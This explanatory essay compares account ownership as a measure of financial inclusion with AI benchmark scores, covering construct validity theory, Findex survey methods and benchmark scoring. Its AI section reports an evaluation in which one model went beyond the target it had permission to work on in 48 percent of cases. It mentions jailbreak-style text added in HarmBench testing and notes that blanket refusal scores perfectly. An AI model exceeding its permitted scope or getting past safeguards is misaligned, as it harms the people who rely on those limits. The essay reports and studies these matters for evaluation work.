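# Do proxy indicators measure what they name? Account ownership as a measure of financial inclusion, and benchmark scores as a measure of AI capability and safety

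## Financial inclusion, AI capability and the idea of construct validity

Financial inclusion means that people have access to financial services that suit them (payments, savings, credit, insurance), use those services, and are better off as a result. Governments and central banks treat it as a policy goal. The figure they most often report is account ownership, the share of adults who have an account at a bank or similar institution, or with a mobile money provider (a phone-based payment service that works without a bank). The main international source for this figure is the Global Findex, a World Bank survey of adults.

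An AI model's capability is what it can do, such as reason, write software or solve mathematical problems. A model's safety is roughly its tendency not to cause harm, whether through its own errors or through misuse. Developers and regulators track both largely through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is typically the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

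Researchers use account ownership as an indicator of financial inclusion, and benchmark scores as an indicator of AI capability and safety. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how to tell whether such indicators are good measures, under the name "construct validity". Social scientists and AI researchers have adopted their vocabulary.

### Why nobody can read these properties off directly

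Accounts are easier to count than financial inclusion in the full sense, the definition of which has grown over time. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion (AFI), a network of central banks and other financial regulators, began with indicators of access and usage and later added quality because its members needed it (AFI, 2020). The G20 governments use the same three dimensions, according to *G20 Financial Inclusion Indicators* (2026) from their Global Partnership for Financial Inclusion (GPFI). Another AFI note, *Advancing Financial Inclusion*, proposes indicators of whether customers meet their financial needs and what results from their use of the services.

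The effects of financial inclusion are the hardest part to measure. To know whether a savings account left a farmer better off, one would have to know how the same farmer would have done without it, and nobody can observe both. Even more basic terms lack agreed definitions. *Determining our focus*, from the data initiative insight2impact (i2i), reports that people who work in the field, when consulted, asked for generally accepted definitions of "uptake" and "usage".

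An AI model's ability is difficult to measure because it extends beyond any list of tasks. Anyone can watch a model solve one equation, but the claim that it can do mathematics also covers equations it has never been given, and this broader claim is the one that matters to users. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care whether a system can file their taxes or teach their children, and hardly at all about how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

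Safety is harder still, because it is largely about what a model will not do, in situations that testers may not have thought of. People also disagree about what safety includes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that benchmarks of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) often rest on contested notions such as "harmlessness".

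Financial inclusion and AI capability are constructs, properties that people want to know about but cannot observe directly. A proxy indicator is something countable that people report in place of a construct. Researchers in both fields already use these terms. i2i's *Developing valid and reliable survey scales* (2017) describes a construct as an unobservable entity that researchers can reach only through questions or statements, and Bean and colleagues call benchmarks proxies for phenomena such as intelligence. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting a measurement as a measure of the construct. A proxy indicator may therefore be good, poor or unexamined.

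### Cronbach, Meehl and Messick

The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 to specify what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out the reasoning. Testers usually checked a test by correlating it with a criterion, an outcome they accepted as what they wanted to measure. An employer can use a block-moving test without knowing what it measures, as long as it identifies good workers. But no such outcome exists for a trait like anxiety proneness, and a psychologist who insists on one has to check each criterion against another, without end.

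Their solution is to ask what else should be true if the test measured the trait. They imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation shows how well X predicts sweating, but it isn't enough to show that X measures anxiety proneness, because X might measure academic ambition instead. They therefore add more invented findings, in which X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make ambition an unlikely explanation.

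Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of expected relations a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from the laws that tie it to other constructs and, at some point in the network, to observable things. So when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory behind the prediction, or the way researchers ran the study.

They also wanted researchers to state how valid a test is, rather than simply call it valid. Researchers can sometimes put bounds on this, because the square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose that creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that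 calls for some creativity, 0.60² = 36% serves as a tentative lower bound on the share that creativity accounts for. Two studies and a definition therefore give a wide range, between 36% and 84% of the variation.

Cronbach and Meehl had already remarked that one validates a principle for making inferences rather than a test. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, made this idea central to validity theory. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that validity belongs to how people interpret scores and how they act on those interpretations, not to the test itself. The testing profession's Standards, as quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021), similarly define validity in terms of the evidence and theory supporting an interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

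Whether account ownership is a valid measure depends on what it is meant to measure and for what purpose. The same percentage may be good evidence that a government could pay benefits electronically to most adults, but poor evidence that most adults could get through a failed harvest. Similarly, a coding score may support the claim that a model solves well-specified problems, but give little support to the claim that it can work out what a client needs.

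Construct validity is a theory of psychological tests, but Messick thought it applies to any summary of consistent performance. He gave the example of the school dropout rate, which is similar in kind to account ownership. For AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* for borrowing the social sciences' measurement process, but warn against simply giving models the tests that psychologists designed for people.

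### Four levels between an idea and a number

The political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, whose main example is democracy, separate four levels. At the top is the background concept, the whole loose collection of meanings that people attach to a word. A researcher narrows it to a systematised concept, usually an explicit definition. Below that comes the instrument, which is any procedure for scoring cases, and at the bottom are the measurements, the scores that the procedure yields. (Adcock and Collier call the two lower levels indicators and scores; Wallach and colleagues, who apply the scheme to AI, prefer instruments and measurements.) For "has an account" and "solves coding tasks" the levels look roughly like this:

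| Level | "Has an account" | "Solves coding tasks" |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by financial inclusion: access, use, quality, being better off | Everything people mean by programming ability: writing code, finding faults, designing a system, judging what to build |
| Systematised concept | An adult has an account at a bank or similar institution, or with a mobile money provider | Given a written problem, a model produces code that behaves as specified |
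| Instrument | Survey questions and a rule for who counts as an owner | A set of problems, automatic checks of the code, a scoring rule |
| Measurement | The percentage of adults who count as owners | The percentage of problems solved |

The scheme separates two disputes that people easily confuse. One is about the definition, namely whether having an account is enough to make a person financially included. The other is about measurement, namely whether the interviewers and the counting rule found the people who have accounts. Better interviewing cannot settle a dispute about the definition. Someone who opened an account and never used it is a correct "yes" under the definition in the table, so any objection to that answer is an objection to the definition.

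Adcock and Collier argue that validation should take the systematised concept as given, and treat disputes about the background concept as important but separate. Wallach and colleagues also use the same kinds of evidence to test the definition itself. Their approach better fits the complaints about account ownership and benchmarks, because critics often object that the definition was too thin. They add that somebody has to choose which cases to measure. The adults or programming problems sampled determine how far the result generalises.

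By their account, AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers who had only a high-level definition and had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Mathematical benchmarks also start from different ideas. MATH was designed with problem-solving in mind, and FrontierMath with an AI system's potential contributions to mathematical research. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that no single definition will do, because a software engineer asks about mathematical ability to find out whether a model will be accurate in some application, whereas a cognitive scientist wants to compare the model with human thinking.

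### Kinds of validity evidence

Adcock and Collier found that scholars had attached 37 different adjectives to the word "validity". Like Messick, they treat the procedures behind these labels as sources of evidence on one question, and a few of the procedures provide most of that evidence.

Content evidence concerns whether the tasks or questions cover the parts of the construct. In one of Adcock and Collier's examples, several scholars defined democracy to include universal suffrage but scored countries on male suffrage alone. Messick calls this fault construct underrepresentation, meaning that the measure omits part of the construct. The opposite fault, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores also reflect something outside the construct, as when a wordy exam in some school subject partly tests reading. Bean and colleagues note that requiring a language model to answer in an awkward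 format can have the same effect. Face validity, the impression that a measure looks reasonable, is much weaker evidence, and Wallach and colleagues would always supplement it.

Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of a different one. The sociologist Kenneth Bollen, for example, found that voter turnout correlates only weakly with other proposed indicators of democracy, and concluded that turnout measures political participation rather than democracy. Adcock and Collier warn that agreement should be interpreted with care. Two indicators may agree because both measure some third thing, and an indicator built to capture what the old ones missed should not agree with them too closely.

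Criterion evidence shows whether a measure predicts an outcome that the construct is supposed to cause. Cronbach and Meehl cite a vocational questionnaire on which college students with high scores for engineering interests were mostly in engineering careers 19 years later. But the criterion can be as questionable as the test. They describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test score that differs from that rating is not obviously wrong.

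In a closely related method, which Adcock and Collier call nomological validation, researchers assume that a well-established causal hypothesis is true and check whether the measure's results support it. They cite a comparison of two measures of democracy against the hypothesis that democracies do not fight one another. The data supported the hypothesis when the researcher used a graded scale but not when he used a yes-or-no classification, which favours the graded scale.

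Researchers can also study how people arrive at their answers. If students keep misreading the questions in a mathematics test, a low score doesn't necessarily mean they are poor at mathematics. Another method is to intervene and observe the effects, as in Cronbach and Meehl's example of coaching. If coaching improves both a pupil's test score and schoolwork, the score reflects a real improvement, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

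Messick included the consequences of using a measure in the idea of validity, and some specialists objected that this overloads the concept. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a firm that measures demeaning text in order to suppress it, and may end up blocking members of the groups it meant to protect when they ask for help writing about their own lives. However, Messick counts a harmful consequence against validity only if it comes from a fault in the measure, so unwelcome results from a sound measure are a problem for policy rather than validity.

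### Indicators that reflect a construct and indicators that compose it

Cronbach and Meehl assumed that test performance reflects the construct, in that the ability exists first and produces the answers. This assumption suits a coding benchmark, where a model solves the task because it can program. It suits account ownership less well, because having an account is part of what being financially included means.

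The difference is easy to write down. Let C be the construct and x₁, x₂ and so on the indicators. If the indicators reflect the construct,

x₁ = a₁C + e₁, x₂ = a₂C + e₂, …

where the a's are weights and the e's are errors. If they compose it, the equation runs the other way:

C = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u

where the b's are weights and u is whatever else goes into the construct. In the reflecting case C is present in every indicator, so the indicators have to move together. Provided that the errors are unrelated to C and to one another, the covariance of x₁ and x₂ equals a₁a₂ times the variance of C. The composing equation puts no condition at all on how x₁ and x₂ relate.

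If models that solve one coding task are no likelier than others to solve a second, that suggests at least one of the tasks measures something other than programming ability. Having an account and having insurance, however, may be unrelated across households, and both would still be parts of financial inclusion. Removing one coding task out of several hundred doesn't change the ability being measured, while removing insurance from inclusion changes what the word means. If a government opens an account for every adult, one part of inclusion has grown, even if nothing else has. But a developer who trains a model on the answers to a test can raise its score without improving the model's ability.

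The choice of statistics depends on whether the indicators reflect the construct or compose it. Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden causes behind many correlated scores, assumes in its usual form that the indicators reflect those causes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a 2026 position paper, recommends it for checking whether a benchmark behaves as one coherent measure, which is reasonable for tasks that draw on one ability. Using it on accounts, loans and insurance assumes that inclusion causes all three. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, warn that composing indicators have serious implications for factor analysis, reliability theory and most other standard approaches to measurement. They call their article a minority report because the predominant view is still that indicators depend on the construct.

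Correlations alone also cannot show which case applies. Accounts, cards and loans may go together only because richer people have more of each, and in the data this can look the same as inclusion causing all three. Bollen and Bauldry (2011) consider the two-way split too simple. In *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, they distinguish several kinds of variable on which a construct may depend. For instance, the distance to the nearest bank branch affects whether people are included but is not part of their inclusion.

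Some AI measures also define the thing they measure instead of reflecting it. Wallach and colleagues' main worked example, the amount of demeaning text in a system's output, is closer to account ownership than to a coding score. Their instrument counts particular patterns, such as equating a social group with an animal or a disease, and adds up the counts. Because the patterns define demeaning text, they do not need to correlate, and a high correlation would prove little. The list must be complete, however, because if it omits slurs, a model that produces slurs but none of the listed patterns scores zero for demeaning text.

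## How the account-ownership figure is produced

In 2024, 79 percent of the world's adults had a financial account, up from 51 percent in 2011. Both figures come from the Global Findex, a survey the World Bank ran in 2011, 2014, 2017, 2021 and 2024. *The Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the World Bank's report on the latest round, explains how the interviews and the counting work.

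The polling company Gallup conducts the interviews as part of its annual World Poll. For the 2024 round it interviewed about 145,000 people in 141 economies (countries, and territories such as Hong Kong), which together have 96 percent of the world's population. Gallup interviews about 1,000 people in most economies, whatever their size, but it interviewed 3,086 in India and 500 in Iceland.

### From a household to a national percentage

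The survey covers civilians aged 15 and over who do not live in institutions, so it excludes groups such as soldiers and prisoners. In most low- and middle-income economies, interviewers visit people at home. Gallup divides the territory into small areas and selects some at random. Where it has population figures, it gives populous areas a greater chance of selection. Interviewers then follow a random route to pick households. They try a household up to three times, at different times of day, before moving to a substitute, so people who are seldom at home may be underrepresented.

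The interviewer lists everyone aged 15 or over in the household, and a handheld device picks one of them at random to interview. Interviewers who work on paper make the selection with a Kish grid, which is a table of numbers. They number the people on the list from oldest to youngest, then find the cell where the column for the last digit of the questionnaire's serial number meets the row for the number of people listed. If the cell contains a 3, they interview the third-oldest.

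This step matters because accounts belong to people rather than households. The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), the official description of the ownership indicator for the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), cautions against comparing surveys of individuals with surveys of household heads, because members of the same household can differ considerably in their use of financial services.

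In most high-income economies, and a few others, Gallup surveys people by telephone instead. It dials random numbers or draws them from a national list, and when it calls a mobile phone, it interviews the person who answers. A telephone survey misses people without phones, who are also less likely to have accounts. In low- and middle-income economies, 31 percent of adults without an account have no mobile phone either. Gallup called only mobile phones in Libya, and its estimate of mobile phone ownership there was 100 percent.

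The interview method can also change between rounds. Because of the pandemic, Gallup interviewed people by phone in 22 economies in 2021, then went back to home visits there in 2024. If the phone interviews missed some people without accounts, the 2021 figures for those economies were too high and the growth since then looks smaller than it was.

Gallup then weights the answers. Once it has picked a household, an adult who lives alone is certain to be the respondent, while one who lives with three other adults has a one-in-four chance, so an answer from the larger household gets four times the weight. Gallup also adjusts the weights so that the sample matches national statistics on gender and age and, where reliable data exist, education or socioeconomic status.

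Suppose that women make up 60 percent of a sample but only half of the country's adults, and that 40 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men have accounts. The raw average is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 percent, and weighting corrects it to 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 percent. In general, if w is a respondent's weight, and y is 1 for an owner and 0 for anyone else,

ownership = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

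Regional averages weight each economy by its population, so India counts for far more than Nepal in the figure for South Asia. Errors in a few large countries can therefore change the totals. Half of the 1.3 billion adults without accounts live in eight economies.

Weights cannot make up for places where Gallup interviewed nobody. In Ethiopia, Gallup left out Amhara, which was under a state of emergency, and the Harari, Somali and Tigray regions. Together, these four regions hold about 30 percent of the population. Gallup also excluded 23 percent of the population in Chad and in Mali, 21 percent in Cameroon and 19 percent in the Democratic Republic of Congo, mostly because areas were unsafe or hard to reach. In several Gulf states, it included non-Arab foreigners only if they could complete the interview in one of a few languages.

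The effect of these exclusions on the national figure depends on account ownership in the missing areas, which the survey does not measure. Ethiopia's reported rate is 49 percent. If nobody in the excluded regions had an account, the national rate would be 0.7 × 49 = 34 percent, and if everybody there had one, it would be 34 + 30 = 64 percent. Both extremes are implausible, but if accounts were half as common there as in the rest of the country, the true rate would be about 42 percent, seven points below the published one.

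### What the margin of error covers

The World Bank publishes a margin of error for each economy. It comes from the formula

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 × D / n)

where n is the number of interviews and D is the design effect, which allows for unequal weights. D is 1 if all respondents have the same weight and rises as the weights diverge, because a sample in which a few answers count heavily carries less information. The 0.25 is the value of p(1 − p) when the share of owners, p, is one half, the case in which chance matters most. The 1.96 sets the margin wide enough to cover the true value in 95 percent of samples.

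Armenia had 1,000 interviews and a design effect of 1.4, so the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 1.4 / 1,000) = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. With 71 percent of Armenian adults reported as owners, the range is roughly 67 to 75 percent. A comparison between two rounds includes sampling error from both. If each has a margin of 3.7 points, the margin for the change is √(3.7² + 3.7²) = 5.2 points, so a rise of four points could be due to chance.

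The formula understates even sampling error, because Klapper and colleagues' design effect leaves out clustering. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so ten interviews in one village provide less information than ten spread across the country. Suppose Gallup held ten interviews in each area and the correlation between neighbours' answers was 0.1. Under the standard formula for clustering, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and Armenia's margin would rise from 3.7 to about 5.1 points.

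The margin of error does not measure validity, because its formula does not take into account what the interviewer asked. If Gallup had asked the same 1,000 Armenians whether they owned a bicycle, the margin would still have been at most 3.7 points. Interviewing 10,000 people would cut it to 1.2 points but would not make account ownership a better measure of financial inclusion. Klapper and colleagues list two kinds of error that the margin omits. Measurement error can come from a bad translation of the questionnaire, and coverage error arises when part of the population has no chance of selection. The regions missing from the Ethiopian survey are an example of coverage error. The published margin for Ethiopia is 4.0 points, which is less than the seven-point gap in the example above.

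### Who counts as an owner

The Findex counts credit unions, microfinance institutions and post offices as institutions similar to a bank, but not pension funds, insurers or brokerages. Mobile money providers qualify if the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, lists them. Each holder of a joint account counts as an owner. The rules for some less obvious cases, given below, come from the report's definition and the World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 Microdata Codebook*, which explains how each variable is built.

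| A person who … | Counts as an owner? |
|---|---|
| opened a bank account years ago and has never used it | Yes |
| registered for mobile money but last used it two years ago | No |
| says she has no bank account but has a debit card | Yes |
| says he has no account but reports that his employer pays his wages into one | Yes |
| gives cash to an agent, who makes a mobile money payment for her | No |
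| says he does not know whether he has an account, and reports no card or payments | No |

(Each row describes somebody with no other account.)

A bank account counts whether or not its owner uses it, so the total includes inactive accounts. A mobile money account counts only if its owner has used it in the past 12 months to pay, send or receive money. The headline figure therefore combines possession of bank accounts with recent use of mobile money. If every mobile money customer in a country stopped using their account for a year, measured ownership would fall even though the accounts stayed open, but it would not change if bank customers did the same.

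This difference matters more as mobile money spreads. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 40 percent of adults had a mobile money account in 2024, up from 27 percent in 2021. Across low- and middle-income economies, account ownership and the share of adults with mobile money, with or without a bank account, grew by the same amount between 2014 and 2024. Bank customers who start to use mobile money also add to that share, so mobile money did not necessarily bring in every new owner. Still, a growing share of account owners have used at least one of their accounts within the year.

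Some people say they have no account and then mention one later in the interview. The Findex counts them as owners if they report that wages, government transfers, a public pension or payments for farm produce went into an account in the past 12 months, or that they paid a utility bill directly from a bank account. In low- and middle-income economies, this reclassifies 2 percent of respondents as owners. The rule has varied a little over time. In 2021, paying school fees from a bank account also counted.

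The Findex counts people who say they have no account as account owners if their other answers imply that they have one, so the UN is not quite right to describe the indicator as measuring only people's "perception" of their ownership. The Findex does not check the answers of people who say they have an account, so its corrections can only raise the figure. According to the World Bank codebook, the people added this way are not asked the follow-up questions for account owners, because the interviewer had already recorded them as having no account.

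The corrections also depend on which questions the interviewer asks. In most high-income economies and Russia, Gallup asked about ownership but not about the payments that reveal further owners. In Algeria, China, Iran, Libya, Mauritius and Ukraine, it used a shortened questionnaire by phone. Klapper and colleagues warn that the figures for all these economies may therefore be too low. The effect is probably small, judging by the 2 percent found elsewhere, but China is large enough for it to affect the world figure.

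### Counting accounts instead of people

Findex data are called demand-side data because they come from asking the people who use financial services. Supply-side data come from the providers. The main international source of supply-side data is the Financial Access Survey of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a questionnaire that central banks and other regulators fill in each year from the records of banks, credit unions, microfinance institutions and mobile money companies. For the latest edition, which covers 2004 to 2024, the IMF received data from 163 economies (IMF, 2025).

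The survey typically reports the number of accounts per 1,000 adults. FRED's *Use of Financial Services* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, shows that Micronesia had 351 household deposit accounts at commercial banks per 1,000 adults in 2024. That would mean an ownership rate of 35 percent if every owner had exactly one account, but about 12 percent if every owner had three. *Financial Access Survey 2024 Highlights* (Beyene, Huayta-Zapata and colleagues, 2024) reports 220 deposit accounts for every 100 adults in the emerging economies of Asia in 2023, so the count there cannot be a share of adults.

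Regulators count accounts because banks' records list accounts. Each bank can count its own customers, but a regulator adding up the banks' totals cannot tell when the same person is a customer of two banks, unless the records share some form of identification. The IMF also asks for the number of depositors, but according to the definition in IndexMundi's *Depositors with commercial banks (per 1,000 adults)*, many countries report the number of accounts instead because they lack information on the holders.

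The IMF's *Financial Access Survey Guidelines and Manual* (2019) explains how regulators should count deposit accounts and depositors. For example, a married couple might share one account at a bank where each also has a savings account and the wife's company has its own. The bank would then have four deposit accounts and three depositors: the husband, the wife and the company. In the breakdown of household accounts by gender, the joint account is counted under both, so each gender has two accounts, although the household has only three. In the Findex survey, the couple would count as two account owners if both were interviewed.

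Working out how many people have accounts from the number of accounts requires estimation. *Measuring Financial Access around the World*, an earlier attempt based on supply-side data from 139 countries, put developed countries at 3.2 accounts per adult but only 81 percent of adults with an account, or about four accounts for each adult who has at least one.

Counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to residents' access. Lithuania and Luxembourg each have more than 1,200 debit cards per 100 adults. Beyene and colleagues attribute these totals largely to PayPal in Luxembourg and, in Lithuania, to cards transferred from the United Kingdom after Brexit, which raised Lithuania's count from 3 million to 13 million in 2020. They also suspect that dormant accounts explain some of the very high deposit counts elsewhere.

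The IMF's manual separates registered mobile money accounts from active ones, which have had a transaction in the past 90 days. This is a stricter test of use than the Findex's 12 months, but many comparisons use registered accounts. *Fintech Expands Financial Services Access, Fast Outpacing Traditional Banking* (Fareed, Huayta and colleagues, 2025) reports that mobile money accounts in Sub-Saharan Africa outnumber deposit accounts by more than two to one. The ratio of users may be different, because one person can hold several accounts. Botswana has about two registered mobile money accounts per adult, although only 61 percent of its adults have an account of any kind, according to the Findex.

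Provider data cover every account at the institutions that report, so unlike a survey of 1,000 people, they have no sampling error and do not rely on anyone's memory. They also cover firms, branches and cash machines. They are cheaper to collect than survey data and come out every year, while the Findex comes out about every three years.

Above all, the IMF's data record the number of digital transactions, which rose from 55 per adult in 2017 to 251 in 2024. The Findex survey can establish whether someone made or received a digital payment in the past year, but few people could say whether they made 55 or 251.

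The gender gap can look much larger when measured by amounts of money instead of account ownership. In the Findex, women's ownership rate worldwide is only 4 points below men's. In the IMF's data, the value of women's deposits is 64 percent of men's, and the value of their loans is 46 percent. These ratios don't cover couples' shared savings, because under the 2019 manual regulators are supposed to leave joint accounts out of the amounts by gender. Only 89 of the 192 economies in the IMF's database supply any figures by gender.

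Provider data reveal little about people without accounts, because banks have no records of non-customers. Researchers need a survey to find out whether such people lack money or documents, or live too far from a branch. The Findex also records each respondent's income group, and Klapper and colleagues use this to show that poorer adults are 11 percentage points less likely than wealthier ones to have an account.

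### Ownership as an official indicator

Account ownership is an official measure of progress toward the Sustainable Development Goals, which United Nations members adopted in 2015 for the years to 2030. Target 8.10, part of the goal on economic growth and decent work, calls on countries to strengthen their financial institutions to "expand access to banking, insurance and financial services for all". Indicator 8.10.2, which tracks this target, is the share of people aged 15 and over who own an account.

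The World Bank is responsible for monitoring this indicator globally and takes the data from the Findex. The IMF's survey supplies the companion figures on bank branches and cash machines, according to the magazine International Finance. Malta's statistics office still uses the UN's 2024 wording for indicator 8.10.2 in metadata updated in March 2026 (NSO Malta, 2026).

The UN's stated rationale for the indicator is that households should be able to get and effectively use appropriate services, which providers offer responsibly in a well-regulated environment. This is much broader than having an account. The indicator does not measure whether a service is appropriate or its provider responsible, and it omits insurance, which is in the target. It also counts individuals rather than households.

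The target sets no percentage for countries to reach, so governments that want a numerical goal have to choose their own. National versions of the indicator can also differ. The Kenya National Bureau of Statistics (2024) defines it for people aged 18 and over, so its figure is not directly comparable with the Findex's 90 percent for Kenya. Leaving out those aged 15 to 17 would tend to raise the rate, since teenagers are probably less likely than older people to have accounts.

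### The World Bank's case for ownership

The World Bank's *Global Findex Database 2021 survey headline findings on account ownership* calls ownership "the fundamental measure of financial inclusion" and the gateway to using financial services. The reasoning is that an account lets people store, send and receive money, and so invest in health, education and businesses. Klapper and colleagues call accounts the foundation of financial inclusion and cite studies that associate ownership with higher consumption, less poverty, more saving and a greater ability to share money with others. An association alone does not show that accounts caused these outcomes.

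Account ownership is also a practical measure. Most people can say whether they have an account, and according to the UN only 0 to 1 percent of respondents say they do not know or refuse to answer. The World Bank can ask the question in nearly every country and has done so since 2011. A composite index of access, use and quality would need a weight for each part, and people would disagree about the weights. In the same survey, the World Bank also asks about payments, saving, borrowing and financial resilience, so it does not treat ownership as the whole of inclusion.

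If people need an account to use other services, the share who can use those services cannot exceed the ownership rate. A low rate is therefore more informative than a high one. In Niger 15 percent of adults have an account, so at least 85 percent cannot receive wages into one of their own. A high rate does not show how many people use the services. India and Kenya have almost the same ownership rate, 89 and 90 percent, but 48 percent of Indian adults made or received a digital payment in the past year, compared with 89 percent of Kenyans.

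People often open an account for a particular purpose, whereas the gateway metaphor implies that they get one first and find uses for it later. Klapper and colleagues report that between one-third and two-thirds of adults with a bank account opened their first one to receive wages or a government payment. The employer or the government created the initial demand for these accounts, though having one may still lead people to save or borrow.

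The best evidence for the gateway argument in the Findex is that 82 percent of account owners in low- and middle-income economies made or received a digital payment in the past year. Part of this is true by definition. People count as owners of a mobile money account only if they used mobile money to pay, send or receive money in that year, and any such transaction also counts as a digital payment. People whom the Findex adds as owners because their wages went into an account likewise count as having received a digital payment. This overlap may partly explain why the ownership and digital payment percentages are nearly equal in Kenya, Ghana (81 and 80) and Uganda (73 and 71). Bank accounts alone would provide a fairer test of whether ownership leads to use, since they count whether or not anyone uses them.

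## How an AI benchmark score is produced

A benchmark score, like the account-ownership figure, depends on decisions about what to measure and how to count it. Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. Somebody then runs the model on the tasks, averages the results and publishes them.

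### Choosing the tasks

Gallup samples from a known population, the adults of a country. Benchmark developers have no list of all mathematical or programming problems, so they must decide what the population is before they can sample from it. They often use whatever tasks are convenient. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43 percent include tasks that the developers wrote themselves, 43 percent reuse tasks from earlier benchmarks, 38 percent use human exams or other existing material, and 31 percent include tasks that a language model generated. Only 17 percent include any tasks picked at random from a defined range, the way Gallup picks households.

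The source of the tasks affects what the score means. AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that results on such problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

### What one point records

Developers also need a rule for marking the answers. The most common rule is exact matching, which 81 percent of the reviewed benchmarks use for at least some tasks. It is inexpensive and gives the same result every time, but it only works if there is one right answer, and a careless version will mark "12.50" wrong because the answer key has "12.5". A language model judges the answers to at least some tasks in 17 percent of the benchmarks, and 13 percent use human raters.

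Many different programs can solve the same problem, so coding benchmarks usually run the model's code and check what it does instead of relying on exact matching. SWE-bench Verified, from 2024, consists of 500 tasks from the history of open-source Python projects. Each task is a fault or missing feature that someone reported and the project's developers later resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the developers' fix, and has to edit the code. The scoring software then runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and is used to check whether the model has solved the problem. The second group passed both before and after, and is used to check whether the model has broken something else. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

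One percentage point on SWE-bench Verified therefore records five tasks in which the edited code passed all of these tests. It does not record whether the code is readable, or whether the project's developers would have accepted it. The tests can also be wrong in both directions. A loose test accepts a fix that works only in the one case it checks, while an overly specific test rejects a good fix because, say, an error message has different wording. (The word "Verified" refers to software developers' screening of the tasks for such faults.)

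HarmBench, a safety benchmark also from 2024, has 400 text requests for harmful content. Testers put each request to the model, often with added text meant to get past its defences. For most requests, a second language model trained as a judge classifies whether the answer fulfils the request. The score is the share of attempts that succeed, so lower is better. With one attempt per request, each percentage point represents four answers counted as harmful. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score.

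Some newer safety tests score what a model does instead of what it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the target in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards it adds in its products, so the 48 percent describes the model without them, not what a customer would have used.

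### Errors by judges

Suppose that a share t of a model's answers are really harmful. The judge misses a share m of these, and wrongly marks a share f of the harmless answers as harmful. Then

recorded rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

If 2 percent of the answers are harmful, and the judge misses 10 percent of those and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest, the recorded rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.7 percent. More than half of the recorded failures are harmless answers that the judge wrongly flagged. A model that gives half as many harmful answers, 1 percent, would get 3.9 percent, which looks like a minor improvement. A tester who knows the judge's two error rates can calculate the true rate from the recorded one, but finding those error rates requires people to check a sample of the verdicts.

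Such checks can also mislead. Suppose a judge and a human rater review the same 100 answers. Both flag one answer as harmful, each flags four that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 91. They agree on 92 percent of the answers, yet the judge caught only one of the five that the human considered harmful. Two raters who each flagged 5 percent of answers at random would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

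*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and found that 26 report no statistic that corrects for chance agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Some omissions may be harmless, since an automated test has no second rater.

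Changing the model that grades the answers can change the scores, even when the models being tested stay the same. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, upgraded its grading models in August 2026 and reported a slight rise in scores, although the rankings stayed largely the same.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent's task might take 50 steps. If the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes about 61 percent of such tasks (0.99⁵⁰). At 98 percent per step, it finishes only about 36 percent. Real agents often recover, but the example shows why a small difference in reliability can produce a large difference in score.

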